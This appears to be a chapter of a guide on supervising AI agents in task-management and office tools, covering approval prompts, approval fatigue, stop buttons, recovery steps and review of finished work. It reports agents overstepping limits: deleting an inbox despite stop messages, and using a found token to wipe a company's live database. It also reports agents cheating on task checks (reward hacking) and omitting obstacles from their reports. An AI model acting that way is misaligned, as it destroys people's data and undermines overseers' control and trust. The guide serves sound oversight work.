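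OpenAI's approval requirements cover a broader class of actions. By default, its workspace agents, which are shared agents that run inside a company's or university's ChatGPT account, need a person's approval for any action that writes to another system, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). The person who builds an agent can change this setting, so a user can't assume that a particular agent will ask for approval. Administrators decide which apps and actions are available at all, and they can restrict the values an action accepts, such as by allowing email only to certain addresses.

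*Safety and approvals*, by the French AI company Mistral, describes three ways users can respond to an approval request from the company's agent, Work. "Continue" approves one action, "Decline" cancels it, and "Always allow" approves the same function for the rest of the session. If a user clicks "Always allow" when the agent wants to post a harmless comment in Linear, the agent can post more comments during that session without the user reading them first.

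A settings page has a similar switch for every function. Mistral suggests allowing searches and lookups in advance while keeping manual approval for functions that create, change, send or delete something. That removes many unnecessary approval requests, although a lookup can still return text containing a planted instruction. The settings apply to only one user, so a colleague's agent may run a function without the approval that Hannah's agent would need.

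An approval gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Workato's *Business approvals*, documentation from a maker of automation software, lists three possible outcomes for each request: approved, rejected or expired. If nobody decides in time, the request expires and the system tells the user why it didn't carry out the action. This is safer than acting without approval, but an urgent task may fail because one manager is on holiday.

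### Plans, single actions and finished batches

Suppose Hannah asks an agent to email 40 suppliers their new delivery dates. She could approve the agent's plan, each email separately, or all the finished drafts at once.

An agent's plan might read "find the suppliers, fill in the template, send the emails". The supervisor can read it in a minute and object if the agent is going to use last year's supplier list, but she can't tell from the plan that the 23rd email will contain the wrong date. Some products don't let users approve a plan before work starts. Mistral's agent often asks clarifying questions, then starts work immediately and displays its steps as it goes.

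If she approves each email, she sees the exact recipient and text, but she has to do this 40 times. No single request will show her that the agent left out a supplier. Baum and colleagues' research leader would have had the same difficulty approving refusals one by one.

With a batch, the agent prepares all 40 drafts and sends nothing until Hannah approves. She can count the drafts, compare the dates with the supplier list and notice the one email that is twice as long as the rest. However, a misunderstanding at the start may spoil every draft before she sees any of them. The agent must also actually be holding the emails, because she can't stop any that it has already sent.

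Reading a few drafts at random can easily miss errors. If two of the 40 contain a wrong date and Hannah reads ten, the chance that both are among the 30 she doesn't read is (30 × 29) / (40 × 39), or about 56%. She would have to read 27 drafts for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Comparing all 40 dates with the list in a spreadsheet would be quicker and would find both.

### What a 97% approval rate means

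Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission dozens of times a day. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97% and suggested that many users were approving prompts by reflex.

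A high approval rate doesn't show this by itself. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful person would approve those. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful and c the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never refuses a harmless request, the approval rate is

1 − h × c

A manager can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is supervising an agent very well or not at all. If 2% of the agent's requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all requests, and one who approves requests without reading them approves 100%.

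Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject. People may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users can reject one simply to ask for changes.

An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

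Real users might do better, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who click fastest may have reached 50 prompts sooner. Even so, the testers missed six out of seven clearly dangerous commands, which is so many that these objections probably don't explain all of the misses.

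Anthropic was making a case for its own product, auto mode, in which a software check replaces most prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Counting the testers' refusals as well would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because people caught just six commands that the check let through. The check did somewhat worse on real cases. In March, Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

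In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, so the change now affects people who don't write code. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had already been starting in a cruder mode that skips all permission prompts. A company that adds prompts to every action may therefore end up with fewer people reading any of them.

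### Better-aimed supervision or complacency

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. It predates auto mode and covers full auto-approval, in which the agent never waits for consent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

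Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counts the work between the agent's start and its next stop as one turn. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's own model sorted these reasons, and the company cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

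Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, their supervision is more targeted, and requiring approval of every action would cause delay without necessarily adding safety.

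The figures also fit growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Some of the increase in interruptions may come from the switch to auto-approval. A person who sees an approval prompt can correct the agent there, whereas a person using auto-approval has to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction. Averages can't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who watch closely.

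*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of people reviewing agents' finished code, leaves a similar question open. It analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by agents. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. In most of the reviews without an approval, reviewers only left comments and did not reject the change.

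Reviewers' growing experience explained the rise in approval of agents' code better than the calendar date did, and the code changes stayed about the same size. Approval of code written by people fell in the same repositories over roughly the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues conclude that habit is a likelier explanation than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who began approving more often also commented less.

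That argument is weaker than it looks, because better code would produce the same pattern. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the added time could have been spent in a queue. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the code's quality, so they can't rule out that the added trust was deserved.

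To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need independent judgments of the agents' actions, including those nobody questioned. They would also have to compare tasks of similar difficulty and follow the same supervisors over time, since those who had bad experiences may have quit long before their 750th session. If supervision is becoming better aimed, fewer harmful actions should get through, and a growing share of interruptions should come when something is going wrong. If people are becoming complacent, more harmful actions should get through as approvals rise.

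Both studies concern software, where an agent's work is unusually easy to supervise. A developer can run tests on the agent's code, compare it with the previous version and discard it before anyone uses it. A supplier email can't be tested this way, so the 40% figure is no evidence that full auto-approval is safe for office teams.

### One hundred prompts or ten

Anthropic's study also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If most actions are easy to undo, a company can have agents ask for human approval only before the few that aren't.

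Suppose an agent sends Hannah 100 prompts a day, two of them for harmful actions, and she has 25 minutes to review them all. With better settings, the agent would send only ten, including the same two. In the first case, assume she catches 11% of harmful requests, midway between the early and late rates in Anthropic's experiment. In the second, assume she catches 80%, which is a guess based on her having time to open the files and check.

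| | 100 prompts | Ten chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each prompt | 15 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 2% | 20% |
| Assumed chance of catching each harmful request | 11% | 80% |
| Harmful requests approved per day, on average | 1.78 | 0.40 |
| Chance of catching both | About 1% | 64% |

Over 20 working days, she would approve about 36 harmful requests in the first case and eight in the second. The higher share of harmful requests might also help her pay attention, because she would have reason to refuse one prompt in five.

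Fewer prompts help only if she spends the extra time reviewing them. If she clicked through the ten prompts as quickly as before and caught 17% of the harmful requests, as the testers did early in a session, she would still approve an average of 1.66 harmful requests a day.

The settings also have to select the right ten actions. If they leave out one of the two harmful ones, it runs without a prompt, and Hannah catches the other 80% of the time, so an average of 1.2 harmful actions a day go through. That is still better than 1.78, but a person who catches 70% of harmful requests among 100 prompts would do better with all 100, letting through only 0.6. The argument for fewer prompts is therefore strongest where people have already stopped reading them.

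Sensible approval requirements would cover irreversible actions, messages to people outside the company, payments, and changes to who can see what. Asana's approval gates cover much of the last category. For the other three, Hannah would need to add approval steps through settings in the connected tools or have the agent stop after preparing a draft.

### When a wrong plan looks right

Approving one plan instead of many actions also reduces the number of prompts, but the supervisor has to recognize a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

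The experiment had four groups. In two, people could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, and in the other two they had to use the plan as written. Within each pair, one group checked every action during execution and could correct it, while the other let the agent work alone. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

The plans for the currency, credit card and repair tasks contained flaws, and the other three were sound. People in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones as often as the sound ones, about 87% of the time on average. The repair plan was the most misleading, with 90% to 97% of people in these groups trusting it.

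The currency task shows how a plan can mislead. The user wanted two transactions, to buy euros and to sell dollars. The plan put both in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so the agent left out one transaction. Nobody in the groups that couldn't edit the plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% did in the groups that could.

He and colleagues think the plans' appearance misled people. The steps were numbered and logically arranged, and they covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." A reader who checks only whether each step makes sense can easily overlook a missing step.

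Editing also damaged sound plans. In the alarm task, the agent got the right result in 89% to 95% of cases when people left the plan alone, but in 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Across all tasks, average plan quality fell slightly when people could edit the plans.

Checking actions during execution helped more consistently, though the improvement was statistically significant in only one task. In the Japan trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was right in 3% to 6% of cases when the agent worked alone and in 22% to 23% when people checked its actions, though most people missed the mistake. Across the experiment, about a third of the runs with a sound plan went wrong, so people still need to check an agent's actions after approving a good plan.

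The data didn't support any of the researchers' four hypotheses. Involving people in planning or execution didn't reliably improve the results or people's judgment of when to trust the agent, but it did increase their workload and lower their confidence.

The experiment probably understates what a good supervisor can do. The participants dealt with imaginary bank accounts and repairs, whereas Hannah knows her own suppliers and would notice if the plan left one out. Participants also couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. The flawed plans all belonged to the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, so the effects of risk and plan quality are hard to separate. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their flawed plans may be even more convincing.

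### Questions to ask before approving

Hannah should compare a plan or action with her original request, because a plan can look complete when she reads it alone. These questions cover the mistakes that are easiest to miss:

1. Does the plan include everything I asked for? In the currency task, counting the requested transactions and then the steps would have revealed the problem.
2. What exactly will change, and who will receive it? Mistral advises users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination. If the prompt doesn't show them, Hannah should ask for a preview.
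3. Did I choose this target, or did the agent? In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.
4. Does my request really cover this action? Anthropic found that its software check usually recognized the danger in the actions it missed, but treated vague consent as permission. "Tidy the campaign board" doesn't tell an agent to delete anything.
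5. Can someone undo it, and who would be affected before then? Mistral warns that its stop button may come too late once an action has reached another system.
6. How long does my approval last? "Always allow" may be fine for searching a project but not for sending messages.
7. Do I know enough to judge this? If the agent wants to change the legal wording in a supplier's contract, Hannah should decline and send the draft to the company's lawyer.

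## Watching, stopping and undoing an agent's work

Once Hannah has approved a plan, she can watch the agent carry it out and step in if something goes wrong. This protects her only if the screen shows enough of what the agent is doing, she notices the problem in time, and the agent stops when she tells it to.

### What the screen shows

A list of runs gives the quickest overview. Jira's list groups a user's agent sessions by whether they need input, are still working or have finished, and shows when each last changed, according to Atlassian's *View and manage agent sessions in Jira*. But an agent listed as "working" could be drafting a brief or could have been repeating the same search for 20 minutes.

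Hannah has to open the run to tell them apart. Mistral's agent shows a checklist, its reasoning and every tool call. For each call, she can see which tool the agent used, what it sent, what came back and whether the call succeeded. On an Asana task, she would click "View activity". The log for GitHub's coding agent Copilot also shows how long the session has lasted and how many tokens it has used, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure usage.

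The agent's reasoning can give an early warning. If the agent writes that it is taking prices from last year's brief, Hannah can interrupt it before it puts them in this year's. If the reasoning and the tool calls differ, she should rely on the tool calls, just as she would rely on an action log over the agent's explanation.

### When to step in

Repeated steps are the easiest sign of trouble to spot, and they often mean the agent is stuck. Repetition is more urgent when the step changes something, such as deleting a batch of messages, because each repeat adds to the damage.

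An agent can also go beyond its task during a run. Hannah asked for one brief, so a call that updates twelve work items is a reason to stop the agent, even if the updates look sensible. Commands that contain words like "all" or "everything" are worth checking twice.

The most serious warning sign is an agent using a credential, such as a password or access token, that its supervisor did not expect. An agent that lacks access should report the problem. If it searches files for another token instead, it may find one without the limits its supervisor set.

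Rising cost without results usually means that an agent is stuck or has taken on too much. GitHub's log shows usage for each session. For Jira, Atlassian notifies administrators when an organization reaches 80% and 100% of its usage allowance, and with pay-as-you-go billing the agents keep working after that. Hannah may never see these warnings, and one runaway session may be too small to trigger them.

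### What a stop command does

A message telling an agent to stop is the weakest way to halt it, because the agent has to read the message and act on it. Copilot responds to a new instruction only after finishing its current tool call, so a message sent while it is running a command to delete 5,000 files won't stop the deletion.

A stop button may only pass on a request. In Linear, the "Send stop request" option sends the agent a signal. Linear's *Signals* requires the agent to take no further action from that moment and to confirm that it has stopped. Whether the agent does so depends on how its developer built it.

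Slack also relies on the developer to make stopping work. It shows a stop button only if the agent's app has signed up to receive stop requests, according to Slack's *Agent sessions*. Otherwise users see a loading indicator they can't click. When someone presses the button, the app has to end the work and update the status. After an hour, Slack changes a session from "processing" to "active", meaning ready for the next prompt, unless the app renews it, so an agent may look idle while it is still working.

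Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. When a user stops a Copilot session, GitHub ends the run but keeps any code changes the agent has already uploaded. Mistral likewise tells users to treat an action as done once it has reached an outside system. If an agent has sent 12 of Hannah's 40 supplier emails, stopping it can prevent at most the other 28 from being sent.

Hannah can test this before she needs it. She could ask the agent to add a comment to each of 20 dummy work items, press stop after the third and count how many more comments appear. A colleague should also try stopping a run that Hannah started, since in Jira only the person who started a run can interact with the agent directly.

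### Three incidents

The three incidents below took place in a mailbox, a company's hosting account and a folder of documents, not in a task management system. They matter to teams that use task boards because agents on those boards increasingly work in mailboxes, shared folders and code as well.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used the OpenClaw agent on her real inbox after it had worked well on a small practice one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of what happened next.

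The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. Compaction lost her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail. One of its commands contained a note with a proposal to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Another note contained an instruction to keep looping until everything old was cleared.

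At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02 and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03, but it continued. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*.

Compaction explains why the agent lost the instruction to wait, but not why it ignored four messages that arrived afterward. Yue's first message was a question, and the agent kept deleting while she waited for an answer. A supervisor who sees an agent deleting things should stop it before asking questions.

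PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The founder, Crane, describes the events in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

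The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the project's rules warned against destructive actions. The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

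The agent used that token to delete the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds. The volume held the company's live data and, by Crane's account, its backups. Crane told Aquino (2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*) that he was at his computer at the time but realized something was wrong only when texts arrived about failing systems.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. After 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the data came back two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted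 company's entire database gets their data* describes the recovery as apparently complete.

According to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the company keeps off-site copies for disasters, even when customers haven't set up backups. The account also explains that a deletion made in Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, whereas the agent's command went through Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, an employee told that customer the deletion was permanent.

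Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its programming interface as well. A confirmation box or undo period that protects people who click may not protect against an agent that uses a different interface.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a set of class notes from 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*. Claude had found one wrong page reference but hadn't edited the notes. It asked whether he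 could restore the files from Dropbox.

The professor could recover his deleted lecture notes because Dropbox had kept earlier versions (NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*). Even a task as seemingly safe as correcting page numbers was risky because the agent could reach other files, including a syllabus he was using that term.

### Damage faster than a person can react

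A fourth case shows how fast an agent can do damage. A developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analyzing stock options, working only on copies. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead somewhere else on the computer. These led to the live files, and the agent's cleanup reached the live files through them, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

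The agent's cleanup script had a safeguard that protected linked folders but not the folders inside them (TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the old test copy and 48,218 were live. The details come from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

The script was deleting about 468 live files a second, so the developer would have lost about 1,400 in the three seconds it might take to read a warning. In the inbox case, at least two minutes passed between Yue's first and fourth messages, long enough for the script to have finished.

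The number of items lost before a person can stop an agent is roughly

L = min(N, r × T)

Here N is the number of items the agent can damage, r is the number it damages per second, and T is the time in seconds between the first damage and the moment the agent stops. T includes the time needed to notice the problem, understand it, reach the stop button and wait for the agent to respond.

With r at 468 files per second, a developer who stopped the script after 30 seconds would have lost about 14,000 files, and after a minute about 28,000. To save 99% of the files, they would have had to stop it after about one second. At PocketOS, one command destroyed everything, so a stop button would have been useless once the command had gone through.

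Watching helps more when damage builds up slowly. If an agent is wrongly changing the due dates of 300 work items, one every five seconds, and Hannah stops it after a minute, she has 12 dates to correct instead of 300. But she can only stop it that early if she is watching, and an agent that needs constant watching saves her little work.

Monitoring can reduce only T, and a person can't bring T down to a fraction of a second. Narrow access reduces N. If the agent works on a test copy, only copies are lost. Backups and reversible actions don't reduce L, but they let someone repair the damage. Narrow access, test copies, backups and reversible actions all work even when the supervisor is away.

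### Making the other protections work

Limits on an agent's access have to cover any credentials it could find. PocketOS had given its agent a job in staging, but a forgotten token gave it access to the live data. Passwords and tokens therefore shouldn't be in files that an agent can read. Railway now recommends a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

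Some products build in a test copy. An agent on the programming platform Replit works in its own copy of a project, and the user applies the changes afterward (Replit's *Task lifecycle*). When someone assigns a coding task to Claude in Jira, Claude works in an isolated session and prepares a draft for that person to review (Atlassian's *Claude Agent for Jira*).

An office team can let the agent practice on a copy of a project, but it should check that the copy is separate from the original. The developer's copy wasn't separate, because its junctions led back to the live files. Hannah could change one item in the copy and see whether the original changes too. She should also check the copy for rules that might email real customers. The copy also needs a realistic amount of material, since Yue's practice inbox was too small to reveal the problem she later ran into.

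Backups protect against an agent only if the agent can't delete them. The developer kept the project's version history in the same folder tree as the files, and the script destroyed both. The version-control program could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't recover the files' contents. Baude's earlier versions survived because Dropbox stored them separately. A team should check whether an agent could delete the backup using all the credentials it can reach, and should practice restoring a file.

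Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Railway's 48-hour delay does this. It also makes monitoring more useful, because someone who notices a bad deletion the next morning can still recover data that an immediate deletion would have removed.

### Which changes to a work item people can reverse

Someone can usually correct a status, due date or description by finding the old value in the work item's history and entering it again. Deletion is harder to reverse, and the four products handle it differently:

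| Product | Recovering a deleted work item | Main catch |
|---|---|---|
| Jira | Only from an export made before the deletion, or by rebuilding it from old notification emails | A rebuilt item gets a new number |
| Asana | From the Deleted view for 30 days | Only the item's creator and whoever deleted it can see it there |
| Linear | With the undo shortcut, or from the team's archives for 30 days | Permanent removal after that |
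| monday.com | From the trash for 30 days | Columns lost when someone moves a group to another board don't go to the trash |

Jira is the riskiest place to let an agent delete things because it has no recycle bin. Atlassian's *Restore deleted work items in Jira Cloud using local backup files* recommends restricting delete permissions and closing or archiving items instead. An agent can tidy a backlog just by closing items, and anyone can then reopen any it closed by mistake. Linear's *Delete and archive issues* also describes reopening closed issues by changing their status.

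An agent doesn't need consent to delete a task it created. If Asana's rule treats agents as it treats people, the agent is then both the creator and the deleter, and no person can see the task in the Deleted view. Hannah can test this by having the agent create and delete a dummy task.

monday.com's help page, *The trash section*, is inconsistent about who can restore an item. One passage limits it to administrators and the person who deleted the item, while another includes anyone who could edit the board. A team should settle this with a test as well.

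Restoring every field an agent changed may not undo the consequences. Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling customer requests, can automatically notify customers when a request changes status, receives a public comment or is resolved (Atlassian's *Customer Notifications won't trigger in Jira Service Management Cloud*). If an agent wrongly resolves 50 requests, a colleague can reopen them all, but the customers may already have read that their problems are fixed. Reopening the requests may send them a second, confusing message.

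Changing a task's status can also start a rule or another agent, which keeps running after someone changes the status back. Dragging the card back may trigger a new run. Anyone reversing many changes at once should first have an administrator turn off the rules and agents attached to the affected columns.

### Recovering from a bad run

When an agent has caused damage, the order of the next steps matters:

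1. Stop the agent. Use the stop button instead of arguing with it in the chat. If it is still acting a few seconds later, close the program it runs in or move straight to the next step. Look for other runs too, because a rule may have started several, and an Asana agent may have scheduled its own return for Friday.

2. Revoke its access. An administrator should disable the agent's account and its connections to email, files and other tools. If a Jira agent works with Hannah's permissions, the administrator can switch off the agent's access to work items without locking her out. Cancel every token the agent could have read, including those meant for other purposes. Disabling the Cursor agent's own login would not have disabled the token it found.

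3. Preserve the action log. Save the tool calls, the work items' histories and the times before anyone starts making repairs, which will add new entries. In Jira, the person who started the run has to do part of this, since nobody else can see the session. If a rule started the agent, the rule's audit log also records what happened, according to Atlassian's *Use third-party coding agents in Jira automation*. The agent's apology can suggest where to look but shouldn't replace the log.

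4. Restore the data. Ask the provider what it has before giving up, since Railway's dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Restore into a copy first and compare it with what people have added since the backup. After PocketOS went back to its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but its payment service was still billing them.

5. Inform those affected. Tell colleagues which items were wrong and for how long, and tell customers which message to ignore. Say what is still missing, so that nobody relies on an incomplete list. If people are about to act on bad information, as the rental companies were on Saturday morning, someone should contact them while others are still working on the first four steps.

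## Checking the result before closing the task

Most runs end without an emergency. The agent posts a closing comment, the card moves to "Done", and Hannah has to decide whether the work is finished. The status alone doesn't show this, because the agent may have set it before anyone compared the work with the request. Atlassian advises teams to treat an agent's output as untrusted until a person or an existing check has verified it, as they would with code from a new contributor.

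### The summary, the log and the object

Hannah can compare the agent's closing summary, the action log and the document, record or board the agent changed. Suppose the agent writes in its closing summary that it checked every price in the autumn brief against the current price list and shared the brief with the design team. The log shows that the agent never opened the price list. The brief's sharing settings show that "the design team" included the outside agency. The brief's audience section is empty, which Hannah couldn't learn from the summary or the log.

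A log can show what the agent did, but not whether the work is right. An entry for opening the price list doesn't show that the agent copied the correct row, and "update succeeded" may mean only that a program accepted the request. In Jira, the history may also show a person's name beside an agent's change. So Hannah has to open the item itself and compare it with her original request. She should do this before reading the summary, because someone who has just read that the prices are correct may check them less carefully.

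Research on coding agents gives some idea of how far to trust an agent's summary. When a coding agent proposes a change, it writes a description for the reviewer. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used software to score how closely these descriptions matched the code edits in meaning. Agents averaged 0.94 on one measure and 0.83 on another, compared with 0.93 and 0.78 for people, so their descriptions were generally about the right changes. But the score would barely change if a description got one number wrong or left out one deleted file, and reviewers need to find such errors. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and could mislead reviewers on a large scale.

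Summaries can also mislead by leaving things out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Hannah's work item asks the agent to list what it couldn't confirm, but an empty list could mean that the agent confirmed everything or that it left something out.

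### How experienced developers review agents' work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily for their jobs, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what they used agents for, how they judged the results and what they found difficult, then grouped the answers into themes. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants gave agents fairly small tasks. The findings are based on participants' own accounts and don't measure how many errors they caught.

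The developers put very different amounts of effort into the four forms of oversight. They all agreed that agents need limits set beforehand, but some spent a long time on the settings while others kept the defaults. In joint planning, they divided the work into small pieces, and one sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code for the agent. They rarely monitored a running agent, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly.

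The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it finished. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demo whose design didn't matter. Review was hard partly because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while trying to understand a program just to make a small change, such as to a font size. Every correction also required another full review, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the first problem.

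Developers took shortcuts with this work. Several treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, and one looked only at the plan and the outcome. That is reasonable for a short task in which every step leaves a visible result, but not when a step, such as checking the figures with finance, may leave no trace in the document. Agents also sometimes depart from approved plans, so the plan is more useful as a checklist that Hannah can use to look for evidence of each step in the object or the log.

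Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if the tests were guaranteed to cover everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. That condition is hard to meet, and the same developer thought people should take full responsibility for the tests. Relying on passing tests is safest when a person has checked them against the requirements and the agent can't change them. It fails when the tests leave out something that matters. For example, a budget in Hannah's brief can add up even if the agent has swapped the amounts for radio and print.

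Skimming was another way to cope with the volume. One developer looked over the names of new functions and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. Skimming can catch problems that are visible at a glance, such as a missing section or a document three times too long, but not a launch date that is off by a day. Another developer asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change. A diagram can show whether the parts connect, but it isn't independent evidence, because the agent drew it.

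The developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This is acceptable for a prototype that can't hurt anyone, but not for a contract clause or a tax calculation if the reviewer doesn't know enough to spot a mistake. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when their answers were similar. Agreement is useful if the agents would make different mistakes, but if both use the same outdated price list, both will give the wrong price.

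The researchers first disagreed about these shortcuts. One saw them as risky, the other as a way of coping, and they settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. That seems fair for developers with more code than they can read, but a team should still decide in advance which work is too important for shortcuts.

### Agents that pass the check without doing the work

All these shortcuts become less reliable if an agent passes a task's checks while violating its intent, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls reward hacking. This is much the same failure as the deceptive optimization that Reddit users reported. According to NIST, the US standards agency, one cause is that developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model may find an unintended way to earn the reward.

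The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios were set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined that goal, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

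| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top may not mean much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan paid for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

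A team choosing a model should consider how often it cheats as well as how skilled it is. Gemini 4 Neon leads several of Zapier's departmental rankings, but it cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests. A model with a low cheating rate can still write incomplete reports. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models more likely to omit obstacles.

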